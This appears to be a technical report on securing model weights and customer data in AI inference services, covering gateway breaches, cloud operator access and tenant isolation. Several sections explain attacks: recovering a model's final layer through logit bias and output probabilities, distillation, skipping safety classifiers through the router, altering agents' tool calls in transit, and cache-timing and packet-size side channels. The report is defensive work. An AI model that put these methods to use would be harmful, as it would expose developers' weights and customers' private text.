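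In the first intrusion, which Fireworks found on 6 October, an attacker used the company's internal credentials. In the second, on 24 October, an attacker reached development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. Sources disagree about which intrusion exposed the incomplete weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes the exposure to the first, and Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second. Either way, the attacker reached stored files rather than reconstructing weights from prompts and answers. The credentials or development machines that gave access to those files therefore indirectly held the customers' models.

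"Incomplete" could mean checkpoints saved before training finished, which can still run, or only parts of the files, which may be useless.

The transcripts came from a Notion feature that classified chats to show customers how they used AI. Notion (2026) found that most had no label identifying the user or workspace. According to Cornelißen, Fireworks had promised Notion not to retain data but had kept some. Yet the November bulletin reported no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from the inference service (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Both accounts could be accurate if the attacker found the chats in a stored dataset and never saw live requests, though users' chats would still have been exposed.

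Uber and the coding-tool maker Cursor also traced incidents to Fireworks. At Uber, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without triggering an alert. At Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of coding-agent records that contained further credentials. Those led to a tampered extension for the coding tool Claude Code, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all these incidents.

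### Changing answers and bypassing filters

An attacker on a gateway can also alter text in transit. This is most dangerous for customers who run agents, because an agent's answers contain tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to take actions such as running a command or sending an email. The software has no way to check whether a tool call came from the model or the gateway, because TLS proves only that the connection reached the gateway. By changing a few answers for one customer, the attacker could run commands on that customer's machines while everyone else's service worked normally.

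If the model server runs in a TEE, it could sign each answer with a key that attestation ties to the approved code. The customer's software would check the signature before acting on a tool call. The signature has to cover the request as well, since the attacker could otherwise substitute a genuine answer to a different question. An output filter that edits a signed answer invalidates the signature, so the filter would have to run inside the TEE or only block answers.

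Someone who controls the router in the example deployment can send requests straight to the model servers, skipping the safety classifiers, the customers' rate limits and the billing service. If the model has dangerous capabilities, this access gives the attacker part of what a weight thief would want. But the attacker still faces the model's safety training and can't remove it by fine-tuning, as someone with a stolen copy of the weights could. The operator can also cut off the attacker's access.

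The operator can make this harder by having the classifiers sign each request they approve and configuring the model servers to refuse anything without a valid signature. The attacker would then have to take over a classifier as well as the router.

### Recovering weights from output probabilities

Many APIs can return the probabilities of likely tokens along with the answer, which helps customers judge how confident the model is. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how an attacker can use these probabilities to recover some of the weights.

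In its last step, a model turns a list of d internal numbers, h, into one score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

W is a matrix of weights with v rows and d columns. The scores in z determine the probabilities. A vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens while d is only 1,000 or 2,000, so the scores can vary in at most d independent directions.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, d is 1 and W is (2, 5, 1). If the internal number is 2, the scores are (4, 10, 2), and if it is 3, they are (6, 15, 3). Every set of scores is a multiple of the same list, so an attacker learns that d is 1 and that the weights are in the proportion 2:5:1, but not their scale.

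For a real model, the attacker collects the scores from more than d prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where H contains the unknown internal numbers, and the rank of Q (the number of independent directions in it) gives d. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then yields WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. G corresponds to the unknown scale in the small example.

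The APIs returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time. Carlini and colleagues obtained the others with logit bias, an option that raises the scores of tokens the customer chooses. For under $20, they recovered the whole last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to the unknown G. Ada's matrix has about 51 million weights (d = 1,024) and Babbage's has about 103 million (d = 2,048). They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost less than $2,000.

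In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Possible defences include refusing requests that both set a logit bias and ask for probabilities, limiting logit bias, and adding noise to the results.

Even a fully successful attack would recover only a small part of a large model. If the trillion-parameter model in the example had a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and 8,192 internal numbers, its last matrix would have 1.06 billion weights, or about 0.1% of the total. The method also depends on the last step being a simple multiplication, so it doesn't extend directly to the earlier layers.

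An attacker on a gateway has one advantage over an ordinary customer here, which is being able to remove the limits on logit bias and probabilities if only the gateway enforces them. The model servers should enforce those limits too.

### Imitating the model from its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it requires no access to weights or probabilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Two of the platforms on Wiz's October list, OpenCode and CommandCode, attributed their breaches to attempted distillation.

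Carlini and colleagues used parameter extraction to recover one layer of a small model for $20, but one layer is not enough to run the model. A distillation campaign yields no weights but can transfer valuable skills to a model the attacker already has. If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would cost $240,000 at $15 per million tokens. This is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model, although the attacker also has to pay for training.

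Stolen access makes such campaigns cheaper. The key that Wiz tracked was used for about 24,000 successful calls an hour. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would take about 28 days.

An attacker with access to a gateway or log store can copy exchanges without sending any requests. Suppose each of the 50 hosts in the example finishes one answer a second. The service then produces 4.3 million exchanges a day, so a log store that keeps everything accumulates 16 million in under four days. Developers look for distillation by watching for suspicious account behaviour, which copying the log doesn't produce. However, the exchanges reflect what customers ask, which may not be what the imitator most needs.

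Outputs are also a slow way to learn about weights. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits. The example's weights take up eight trillion bits, so reconstructing all of them would require at least 470 billion tokens, even if every token revealed the maximum about the weights. The 16 billion tokens in the calculation above would be about a thirtieth of that minimum, and no known method comes close to the minimum.

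### Moving towards the weights

All of this assumes that the token-only component cannot reach the weights, which can stop being true without anyone changing the component. For example, one of the developer's engineers might use the company's own model to write code and send it a file containing a password for the build system. The log store would then contain the password, and anyone who could read the logs could change the software on the model hosts. This would make the log store an indirect holder until somebody revoked the password. The Cursor incident followed a similar path, from stored agent records to software that users installed.

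Gateways can also have more permissions than they need. In the LiteLLM tests, Wiz reached the cloud credentials of the gateway's machine. If those credentials could change the KMS policy or start a program on a model host, the gateway would have been an indirect holder of the weights from the beginning.

Monitoring systems can also give attackers a way in. Miller reports that the November breach at Phala involved the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At NEAR AI, the entry point was the proxy that forwarded prompts to the model server.

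The operator can search the logs for credentials and delete any it finds, store its own staff's requests separately, and give the gateways an account with no rights over the model hosts. It can also place canary tokens (fake credentials that trigger an alert when used) in its own prompts and logs, to get a warning before an attacker finds a real password.

An attacker who has taken over a model server can send the weights out through a gateway, so operators also limit outgoing traffic.

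### Ranking the components

Each component needs separate ratings for the risk to the weights and the risk to customers' text, because a single score would hide the difference. The table assumes that none of the components has credentials that could be used to reach one that holds the weights.

| Component | Risk to the weights | Risk to customers | Main reason for the customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
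| API gateway | Low | High | Can read and alter all requests and answers |
| Front ends that parse input | Low | High | Each can read and alter a share of the traffic |
| Router | Low | High | Can read and alter requests and bypass the filters |
| Log store | Low | High | Holds text from long before the break-in |
| Safety classifiers and output filters | Low | High | Can read all the text and let harmful requests through |
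| Billing service | Very low | Medium | Holds account details but no prompts |

A copy of the log store gives an attacker as much text as 180 days on one of the six front ends. At 4.3 million exchanges a day, each front end handles about 720,000 if the load is even, while a log store that keeps thirty days of text holds about 130 million. Reducing retention to three days would cut the stored text by nine tenths. But the log store can't alter an answer, so customers who run agents may have more to fear from the gateway.

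## Separating tenants who share a batch, a cache and an accelerator

Customers' text can also leak without a break-in at a gateway or log store. Each of the 50 hosts in the example deployment serves many customers, or tenants, at once. One tenant might receive another's text by mistake or deduce it from response times.

### What tenants share

At each decode step, every request contributes one row of numbers, and the model server stacks the rows into a batch. With continuous batching, a request joins as soon as there is room and leaves when its answer ends. Multiplying the batch by the weights doesn't mix the tenants' data, because each result depends on only one row. For example, if the weights are (3, 5), one tenant's row (1, 2) gives 13 and another's row (4, 0) gives 12.

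The attention mechanism also needs each request's earlier tokens, which the server has to find in the KV cache. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM and SGLang do this. The server reserves one large region of accelerator memory at startup and divides it into blocks of equal size. A block table lists each request's blocks, and the accelerator looks up addresses in it.

Prefix caching lets the block tables of several requests point to the same block. A token's KV cache entries depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts with the same opening have the same entries for that opening. If 1,000 prompts begin with the same 10,000 tokens, the server can process those tokens once instead of 1,000 times. Requests may read a shared block but must not write to it.

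Only the server's bookkeeping keeps tenants' data in the KV cache separate. The accelerator's memory protection separates programs, but the whole cache belongs to one program. If the server's block table lists the wrong block for a request, the accelerator reads it like any other. *BlockJack* (2026) simulated memory faults that changed a single table entry, which put another user's data into replies on all seven models tested. A confidential VM doesn't prevent this, because all the tenants' data is inside the same VM.

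### Errors that mix up tenants

Cheong and colleagues collected 29 already fixed KV cache bugs, seven in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. In one SGLang bug, the server freed a block that the prefix cache still listed. The next request filled the block with its own data, and a later request that began with the cached text read that data instead. The server did not crash, and ordinary memory checkers miss such errors because every access stays inside a valid region.

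KVGuard, a checker by Cheong and colleagues, records which requests may read or write each block and which entries the server has filled. It found eight more bugs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. They intend it for testing, not production. Some of the 37 bugs found in total are not leaks and only corrupt an answer.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for such errors from outside. Their tool sent vLLM and SGLang many valid requests while varying when they arrived, overlapped and stopped. It found 15 potential flaws, and developers confirmed ten of them. Seven were failures to isolate requests.

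To measure the effect of one vLLM flaw, Zhao and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter model maths problems under three conditions: alone, beside an ordinary request, and beside a request that triggered the flaw. They repeated each condition ten times. Answers became wrong only in the third condition, and they still read fluently. The researchers attribute the errors to KV cache data left over from another request. But when they replaced the triggering prompt with three unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same, so those answers apparently contained none of the other user's text.

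OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) lists this flaw as disputed and rates its severity at 2.9 out of 10. It quotes a third party's explanation that grouping requests differently can make vLLM use kernels that round numbers differently. The answers stayed stable when an ordinary request ran alongside, which counts against this explanation, although the triggering request may have changed the batch in a way the ordinary one did not. Repeating the test with vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which is meant to remove these differences, would help show whether rounding is the cause. For now, the SGLang bug is better evidence that one tenant's data can reach another.

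Components outside the model server can also send data to the wrong user. *AI API security* (2026), by the browser security vendor cside, describes a ChatGPT leak in March 2023. A bug in a caching library returned data to the wrong users after requests were cancelled. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI told about 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers that someone else might have seen their billing details. OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug.

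cside also reports that some users of Anthropic's API received answers to other people's prompts on 5 June 2026. The evidence consists of screenshots and users' own accounts. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, Anthropic's incident report describes elevated errors on five models and does not mention any exposure of customer data.

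If the model server encrypted each answer to the key of the customer who sent the request, a mix-up further along the path would deliver only unreadable data. Encryption can't protect against a mistake in the block table, because the wrong data is part of the answer before it is encrypted.

One tenant can harm others without seeing their text. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, one client sent vLLM one valid request at a time and almost stopped the service for eight others. Only 16 of their requests produced a first token in 47 minutes, compared with 3,618 in the period before, and the server reported no error.

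### Response times that reveal a cached prompt

If tenants share a prefix cache, an attacker can send a guess at another tenant's prompt and learn from a fast response that someone else recently sent the same text. This works best for forms and templates, where only a name or a diagnosis varies.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical tests of response times to find that seven API providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between all their users. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation.

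Separating caches by account protects customers only if they have their own accounts with the provider. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrates an attack on a document-summarising application that sent every user's request through one DeepSeek account. One user could infer which documents another had submitted. If no other traffic pushes entries out, the attacker has until the cache expires, about five minutes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fahey investigates whether OpenRouter creates the same problem by sending many customers' requests under shared credentials. A reseller can avoid it by telling the provider which customer each request belongs to, if the provider can separate caches by customer.

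Some APIs reveal cache use directly, for example by reporting the number of cached tokens on the bill, so hiding the time difference may not be enough. Some caches also reuse passages from anywhere in a prompt, and *HijackKV* (2026) shows that attackers can use this to change another request's output.

### Packet sizes that reveal a topic

An observer on the same Wi-Fi network, or at an internet provider, can't read an encrypted answer but can see the size and timing of its packets. Services usually stream answers a few tokens at a time, and encryption barely changes the length of each piece. A packet containing "cancer" is three bytes longer than one containing "flu". The timing also varies with the text, because some methods of speeding up inference produce predictable passages faster.

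*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) tested this on the ChatGPT website. It trained a small neural network on packet sizes and intervals to recognise a conversation's topic and which of ten common languages it was in. The experiment was run 300 times for each language and 20 times for each question.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that pick out conversations about one sensitive topic from other traffic, and calls the vulnerability industry-wide. Using such a classifier for mass surveillance is harder than using it to watch a single suspect, because it must raise very few false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 100 unrelated conversations for each relevant one.

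Grouping tokens hides some of this information. *NetEcho* (2025) notes that when a packet contains several tokens, an observer can determine only their total length. If the example deployment took 30 milliseconds per token and sent ten at a time, customers would wait 0.3 seconds for each group. Padding every group to the same size would hide its total length as well, and sending groups at fixed intervals would hide variations in speed. The number of groups would still reveal roughly how long the answer was.

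### GIFT: tracking who owns each part of the accelerator's memory

GIFT, the version of vLLM by Shi and colleagues whose scheduler handles only ciphertext, enforces the boundary between tenants outside the model server's bookkeeping. It tracks the owner of each segment of accelerator memory, which is either one customer or the model itself. It works as follows:

1. At startup, the monitor loads the weights, labels them as model parameters and registers the kernels it will allow.
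2. The customer's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with the customer's key. It adds a random number to each token so that repeated tokens look different.
3. vLLM schedules the encrypted requests and asks the monitor to run kernels on particular parts of memory.
4. Before each kernel runs, the monitor applies a rule describing which inputs affect which outputs. If data from two customers would mix, it refuses.
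5. Otherwise, it decrypts any new input, runs the kernel and records who owns each output.
6. When data leaves the accelerator for vLLM, the monitor encrypts it with its owner's key.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the kind of attack GIFT stops. They used a known flaw to run code in an ordinary vLLM server and made its block table always return the first request's blocks. When two users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, both received a reply addressed to Alice. Under GIFT, the monitor would detect that Bob's calculation was about to use Alice's blocks and block it from running.

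Shi and colleagues kept the tracking overhead low by recording owners for whole rows or cache blocks, so a batch of 32 requests with 8,192 numbers each needs 32 records instead of 262,144. The monitor also uses the processor to check the next kernel while the accelerator runs earlier ones. On Nvidia A800 accelerators, throughput fell by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, which separates prefill from decode.

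GIFT trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor. GIFT-CC removes the need for that trust by running the monitor in a confidential VM, where it controls accelerators in confidential mode. Customers check its attestation before they establish a secure connection. About 3.6 million lines of code from vLLM and the libraries it uses stay outside the trusted execution environment.

On one H100, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 3.2% with vLLM and 6.7% with DistServe. The largest loss was 10.7%, with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check. Confidential mode caused most of that loss. GIFT-CC was at most 2.4% slower than the same software running inside a trusted execution environment.

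These figures probably leave out the effect of losing shared prefix caching. Each block that holds a customer's data can have only one owner, so customers can't share cached prefixes, and vLLM can't recognise matching prefixes in the ciphertext. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they switched on, so a service that relies on it could lose more performance than the tests suggest. The operator's safety classifiers also can't read the prompts unless the classifiers run inside the protected area.

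GIFT does not cover timing attacks or one tenant starving the others of resources. It also depends on rules that describe the kernels correctly. Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of kernels, partly by hand, and checked them against versions of the kernels translated into C++. The monitor might miss a kernel that leaves part of its output unfilled, as in the vLLM flaw described earlier, because it would record the customer as the owner of any data already there.

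### Comparing the options

Giving each tenant a separate cache stops tenants from using response times to detect one another's cached prompts. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this separation delayed the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3–38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes sharing only the entries that a classifier labels free of private data, which avoids much of the delay but exposes any private entry the classifier mislabels.

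A simpler rule might suit the example deployment. Its developer could share the cache for prompt openings it wrote itself, such as the standard instructions of its chat application, and separate everything after them. The developer should not share an opening it wants to keep secret, because an attacker could test guesses about it too.

A server can delay answers to cached prompts until they take as long as answers to uncached ones. This still saves computation, but customers lose the speed benefit. The right delay is hard to set because the normal response time changes with the load.

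Dedicated accelerators prevent tenants from sharing a batch or cache. Suppose ten customers each need a fifth of a host. Two shared hosts could serve them all, but giving each customer a dedicated host would require ten hosts, so eight more machines would hold plaintext weights.

Hardware partitioning, such as Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, divides one accelerator into up to seven parts with separate memory. It separates programs, so each tenant needs its own model server and copy of the weights. Seven copies of an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight take up 112 gigabytes. In the example deployment, one copy of the weights already takes up 125 gigabytes on each accelerator, which leaves no room for a second.

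| Option | Mixed-up cache blocks | Timing of cached prompts | Network observer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per customer | Still possible | Stopped between customers | Still possible | Slower first token |
| Delayed answers | Still possible | Reduced | Still possible | No speed gain from caching |
| Padded and grouped tokens | Still possible | Still possible | Reduced | Less smooth streaming, more traffic |
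| GIFT | Stopped if the rules are correct | Not a goal | Still possible | Up to 4.1% of throughput, no shared prefixes |
| Dedicated accelerators | Stopped between customers | Stopped between customers | Still possible | More hosts and copies of the weights |
| Hardware partitions | Stopped between customers | Stopped between customers | Still possible | A copy of the weights per partition |

### When a leak between tenants threatens the weights

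A wrong entry in the block table normally points to another part of the KV cache, so it exposes text rather than weights. If the block number were too large and the kernel did not check it, the accelerator might read weights as if they were cached tokens. The attacker would still receive only the text the model generated, which would be far too slow a way to copy a terabyte of weights. A write to the wrong place could do more harm, because it could alter the weights and therefore every tenant's answers.

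An attacker's code running in the model server is much more dangerous than a bookkeeping error. The attacker in Shi and colleagues' demonstration could have copied the weights as well as Alice's name. An operator who discovers a leak between tenants should therefore find out which of the two caused it.

Response times can also reveal details of a model's architecture. Gu, Li and colleagues used them to find evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, had a decoder-only architecture, which was not public. This gives an attacker part of the architecture but none of the weights.

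Some services load customers' adapters beside a shared model, so tenants may have their own weights to protect. If the server applied the wrong adapter, one customer could use another's private model without obtaining a copy. Zhao and colleagues crashed SGLang by sending valid requests that left its scheduler with an incorrect list of loaded adapters. They did not report that any customer's request was processed with another customer's adapter.

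GIFT keeps vLLM away from the weights, so a flaw in vLLM no longer gives an attacker direct access to them. However, under GIFT's rules, the result of combining a customer's data with the weights belongs to that customer. An attacker who controlled vLLM and had a customer account might collect the outputs of individual layers and calculate the weights from them, as the customer's VM could in Talaria. The monitor could prevent this by releasing only finished tokens.

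## Placing the boundaries when a third-party cloud serves the model

So far, the developer in the example has controlled the account its 50 hosts run in. But many customers use proprietary models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose employees may then be able to access the weights.

### Three arrangements

A developer can run its model servers on machines rented from a cloud provider, give the weights to the provider, which then runs the model as one of its services, or let a customer run the model in the customer's building. The table shows who normally controls what in each case, and how to classify the administrators employed by the machines' owner.

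| | Developer rents machines | Cloud runs the service | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer | Cloud | Customer |
| Server software | Developer | Cloud, often with the developer's code | Developer builds it, customer starts it |
| Key to the weights | Developer, unless it uses the cloud's KMS | Usually the cloud | Developer, unless the KMS is an ordinary server on site |
| Logs of customers' text | Developer | Cloud | Customer |
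| Building and hardware | Cloud | Cloud | Customer |
| Administrators, ordinary machines | Indirect holders | Indirect holders | Indirect holders |
| Administrators, TEEs and a key out of their reach | Ciphertext carriers | Indirect holders if they approve the software | Ciphertext carriers |

The cloud's employees maintain the hardware and hypervisor of rented machines but don't need to log in to the developer's VMs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the cloud also avoid installing its own management programs in them. Such a program would run inside the confidential VM, so anyone who could update it would be an indirect holder of the weights.

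TEEs help less when the cloud provider runs the model as its own service. The provider's engineers have to update and repair the model server, so they decide which code can access the weights. The model's developer could change this by keeping control of the key-release policy and the list of approved images.

### Who runs the model servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Amazon Bedrock itself. According to *Data protection*, a page in the AWS documentation, AWS has one account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies its inference and training software into the account. This keeps the logs and customers' prompts away from the developer, but it puts the developer's weights in an account that another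 company controls.

Bedrock's newer inference engine, Mantle, restricts what AWS's own employees can do. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which AWS published in December 2025, describes machines without SSH, serial consoles or any other way to log in. The machines accept only signed software updates, and the hardware attests the services that handle the weights.

AWS wrote its guarantee to cover customers' data, such as prompts and answers. A machine that nobody can log in to should protect the weights as well, but AWS does not explain who can sign an update or who controls the key to the weights. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026) credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but gives no details. Anyone who can sign an update on their own indirectly holds the weights, and an outsider can't tell how many people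 can do so.

The latest GPT and Claude models are available through Mantle's endpoint, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* also lists an older Bedrock endpoint, and Mantle's guarantee may not apply to customers who use that one.

The guarantee for text has exceptions too. AWS reserves the right to store or review prompts and answers in limited circumstances, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS's *Data retention* says that some developers require Amazon to have people review text before it can offer their models. The reviewers work for AWS and do not pass the text to the developer. AWS previously required customers of certain models to let it share their text with the developer, but it now describes that setting as a legacy mode.

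AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. AWS provides the login, permissions and billing. The company in charge of the model servers therefore depends on which way the customer buys Claude through AWS.

Google also has two offerings. On Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI, Google Cloud sells Claude and Mistral models as a managed API. Google operates this service, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, so it runs the weights of companies that compete with its own Gemini models. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes access to the full Claude Platform, with inference on Google's cloud. Anthropic probably operates this second service, as it does the equivalent on AWS, but the location of the machines doesn't establish who operates it.

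Microsoft sells both OpenAI's models and Claude through a service called Foundry, but treats them differently. It hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure cloud, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts. Authorised Microsoft employees can read text that the abuse monitoring system has flagged. They need a manager's approval, work from secured workstations and look up text by request number. Microsoft does not explain in similar detail who can access OpenAI's weights. It says only that it encrypts customers' fine-tuned models in storage while they are not deployed.

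Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry itself, and customers choose between two hosting options, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In the version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's machines handle everything from the incoming request to the GPU inference (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The customer pays Microsoft, but Anthropic is in the position of a developer renting machines to hold its weights. The other version runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Requests still go to an Azure address, and responses include an identifier from Azure's API management service, so a Microsoft gateway probably handles the text without holding the weights.

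Only seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry can run on Azure. The most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic does not say whether the reason is security, capacity or something else. Security alone would be an odd explanation, because AWS has also offered Fable 5 through Bedrock, where AWS operates the servers.

| Offering | Runs the model servers | Machines | Class of the cloud's staff | What a model owner should still ask |
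|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Indirect holders, at least those who can sign updates | How many can sign, and who can release the key |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | "Anthropic-managed" | Depends on who owns the machines | Who owns them |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Indirect holders | Which employees can reach the weights |
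| Full Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Probably Anthropic | Google | Depends on the use of TEEs | Who operates the servers and holds the key |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Indirect holders | Which employees can reach the weights |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Depends on the use of TEEs | Whether the accelerators run in confidential mode |
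| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Probably token-only, at the gateway | Who owns the buildings |

### AWS Nitro and the claim of no operator access

AWS makes the most specific promise about its own employees. The promise depends on Nitro, the hardware and software beneath the VMs that AWS has introduced since 2018. Nitro cards handle storage and networking separately from the main processor, a security chip protects the firmware, and a small hypervisor with no login divides the machine into VMs.

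According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read a VM's memory or read customers' data on encrypted disks. Employees with the highest privileges can maintain a server only through a limited set of administrative commands. AWS logs every use of these commands, and none of them gives access to customers' data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that AWS's service terms contain the same restrictions, so breaking them would also breach a contract.

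The promise does not cover weights saved on an unencrypted network disk. The developer's own administrators may also still be able to log in to the VMs. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes VM images that block their access too.

If the claim is true, an ordinary AWS employee can't obtain the weights. AWS as a company remains an indirect holder, because it writes and signs the software that enforces the restriction. With Nitro, AWS both makes the protection and runs the machine, whereas in a confidential VM based on Intel's or AMD's technology, different companies do these things. The design can give a model owner considerable reassurance about a dishonest technician, but an owner worried about a decision by AWS itself has to rely on the contract and on AWS's interest in keeping its customers.

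### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023) assess seven claims in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to hosts, reach customers' data through administrative commands, read stored data or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorisation, that AWS logs every use of these commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

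Redford and Kuan concluded that the design supports all seven. An administrator needs a short-lived token that works only for particular commands and machines, and quotas limit how many systems one person can affect. They say AWS chose a design in which an attack by a malicious employee would do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure.

The reviewers reached these conclusions by interviewing Nitro's senior engineers and reading AWS's design documents. They did no practical tests and did not examine the implementation in detail. They write that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the finished system matches its design. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security.

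NCC found that the system would keep employees out if AWS had built it as described, which is useful evidence but much less than verification. Later descriptions of the review overstate this finding. AWS announced that NCC had "affirmed our claims", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a third party verified Nitro's restrictions on operators.

The outside review's report does not mention accelerators, which hold a served model's weights nearly all the time. In April 2024, a year after the review, AWS published goals for AI workloads, which AWSInsider (2024) summarises. The goals require that operators have no access to model weights and that AWS encrypt all externally accessible links between accelerators. Wilson now states that Nitro enforces confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design". That may well be true, but the outside review provides no evidence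 for it. AWS also describes encrypting VM memory on recent processors, which is separate from accelerator memory.

NCC's findings apply to Nitro as it was in early 2023, and Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later changes. AWS made a large change in 2026, when it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine. The engine's 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof establish, among other things, that data cannot flow between VMs without authorisation. This is far stronger evidence than interviews, and it covers an area close to the hypervisor that NCC left out. But the proof concerns the software that separates VMs, so a model owner can't learn from it whether a technician could read an accelerator's memory or who can approve the next version. NCC's review is still the only outside one that Wilson lists.

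### Whether a cloud's employees count as insiders

These gaps led to a public argument about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections Anthropic promises as its models become more capable. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the weights of models at a level called ASL-3. These attackers included criminal hackers and "corporate espionage teams". A change in May 2025 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights".

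Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reasoned as follows:

1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive could give such a team physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
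4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights.

He pointed out that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs recommends protections that most data centres lack. He complained that the company was not doing something it had promised, which would make the policy a poor guide to its behaviour, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because of its exclusion for insiders.

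Karnofsky argued for a broad definition because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for the same reasons, whoever employs them. A company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain them. He also doubted that executives would approve a theft of the weights. In a separate exchange that Habryka quotes, a critic argued that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than the weights were worth and could send executives to prison.

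Habryka estimated that a broad definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the number because he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy instead referred to systems that process weights.

That answer weakens his defence, because a data centre manager can probably get to the machines but has no authorised access to the weights. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, the exclusion doesn't apply to that manager, so Anthropic would have to guard against them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it hard to extract the weights, but he was not confident, and he said he would push for clearer wording.

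One commenter on Habryka's post argued that standing next to a server is different from having access to its data, and cited Nitro and NCC's review of it. The review can't support that argument, because it excluded physical security. The interposer attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs support Habryka's position, although those researchers did not attack Nitro.

Habryka's second step is weaker than he presents it. He inferred where the weights were from where customers could buy Claude, but a cloud can sell a model that runs elsewhere. Microsoft does this with the version of Claude hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure. The inference is sound for Bedrock, because AWS describes deploying the models in its own accounts.

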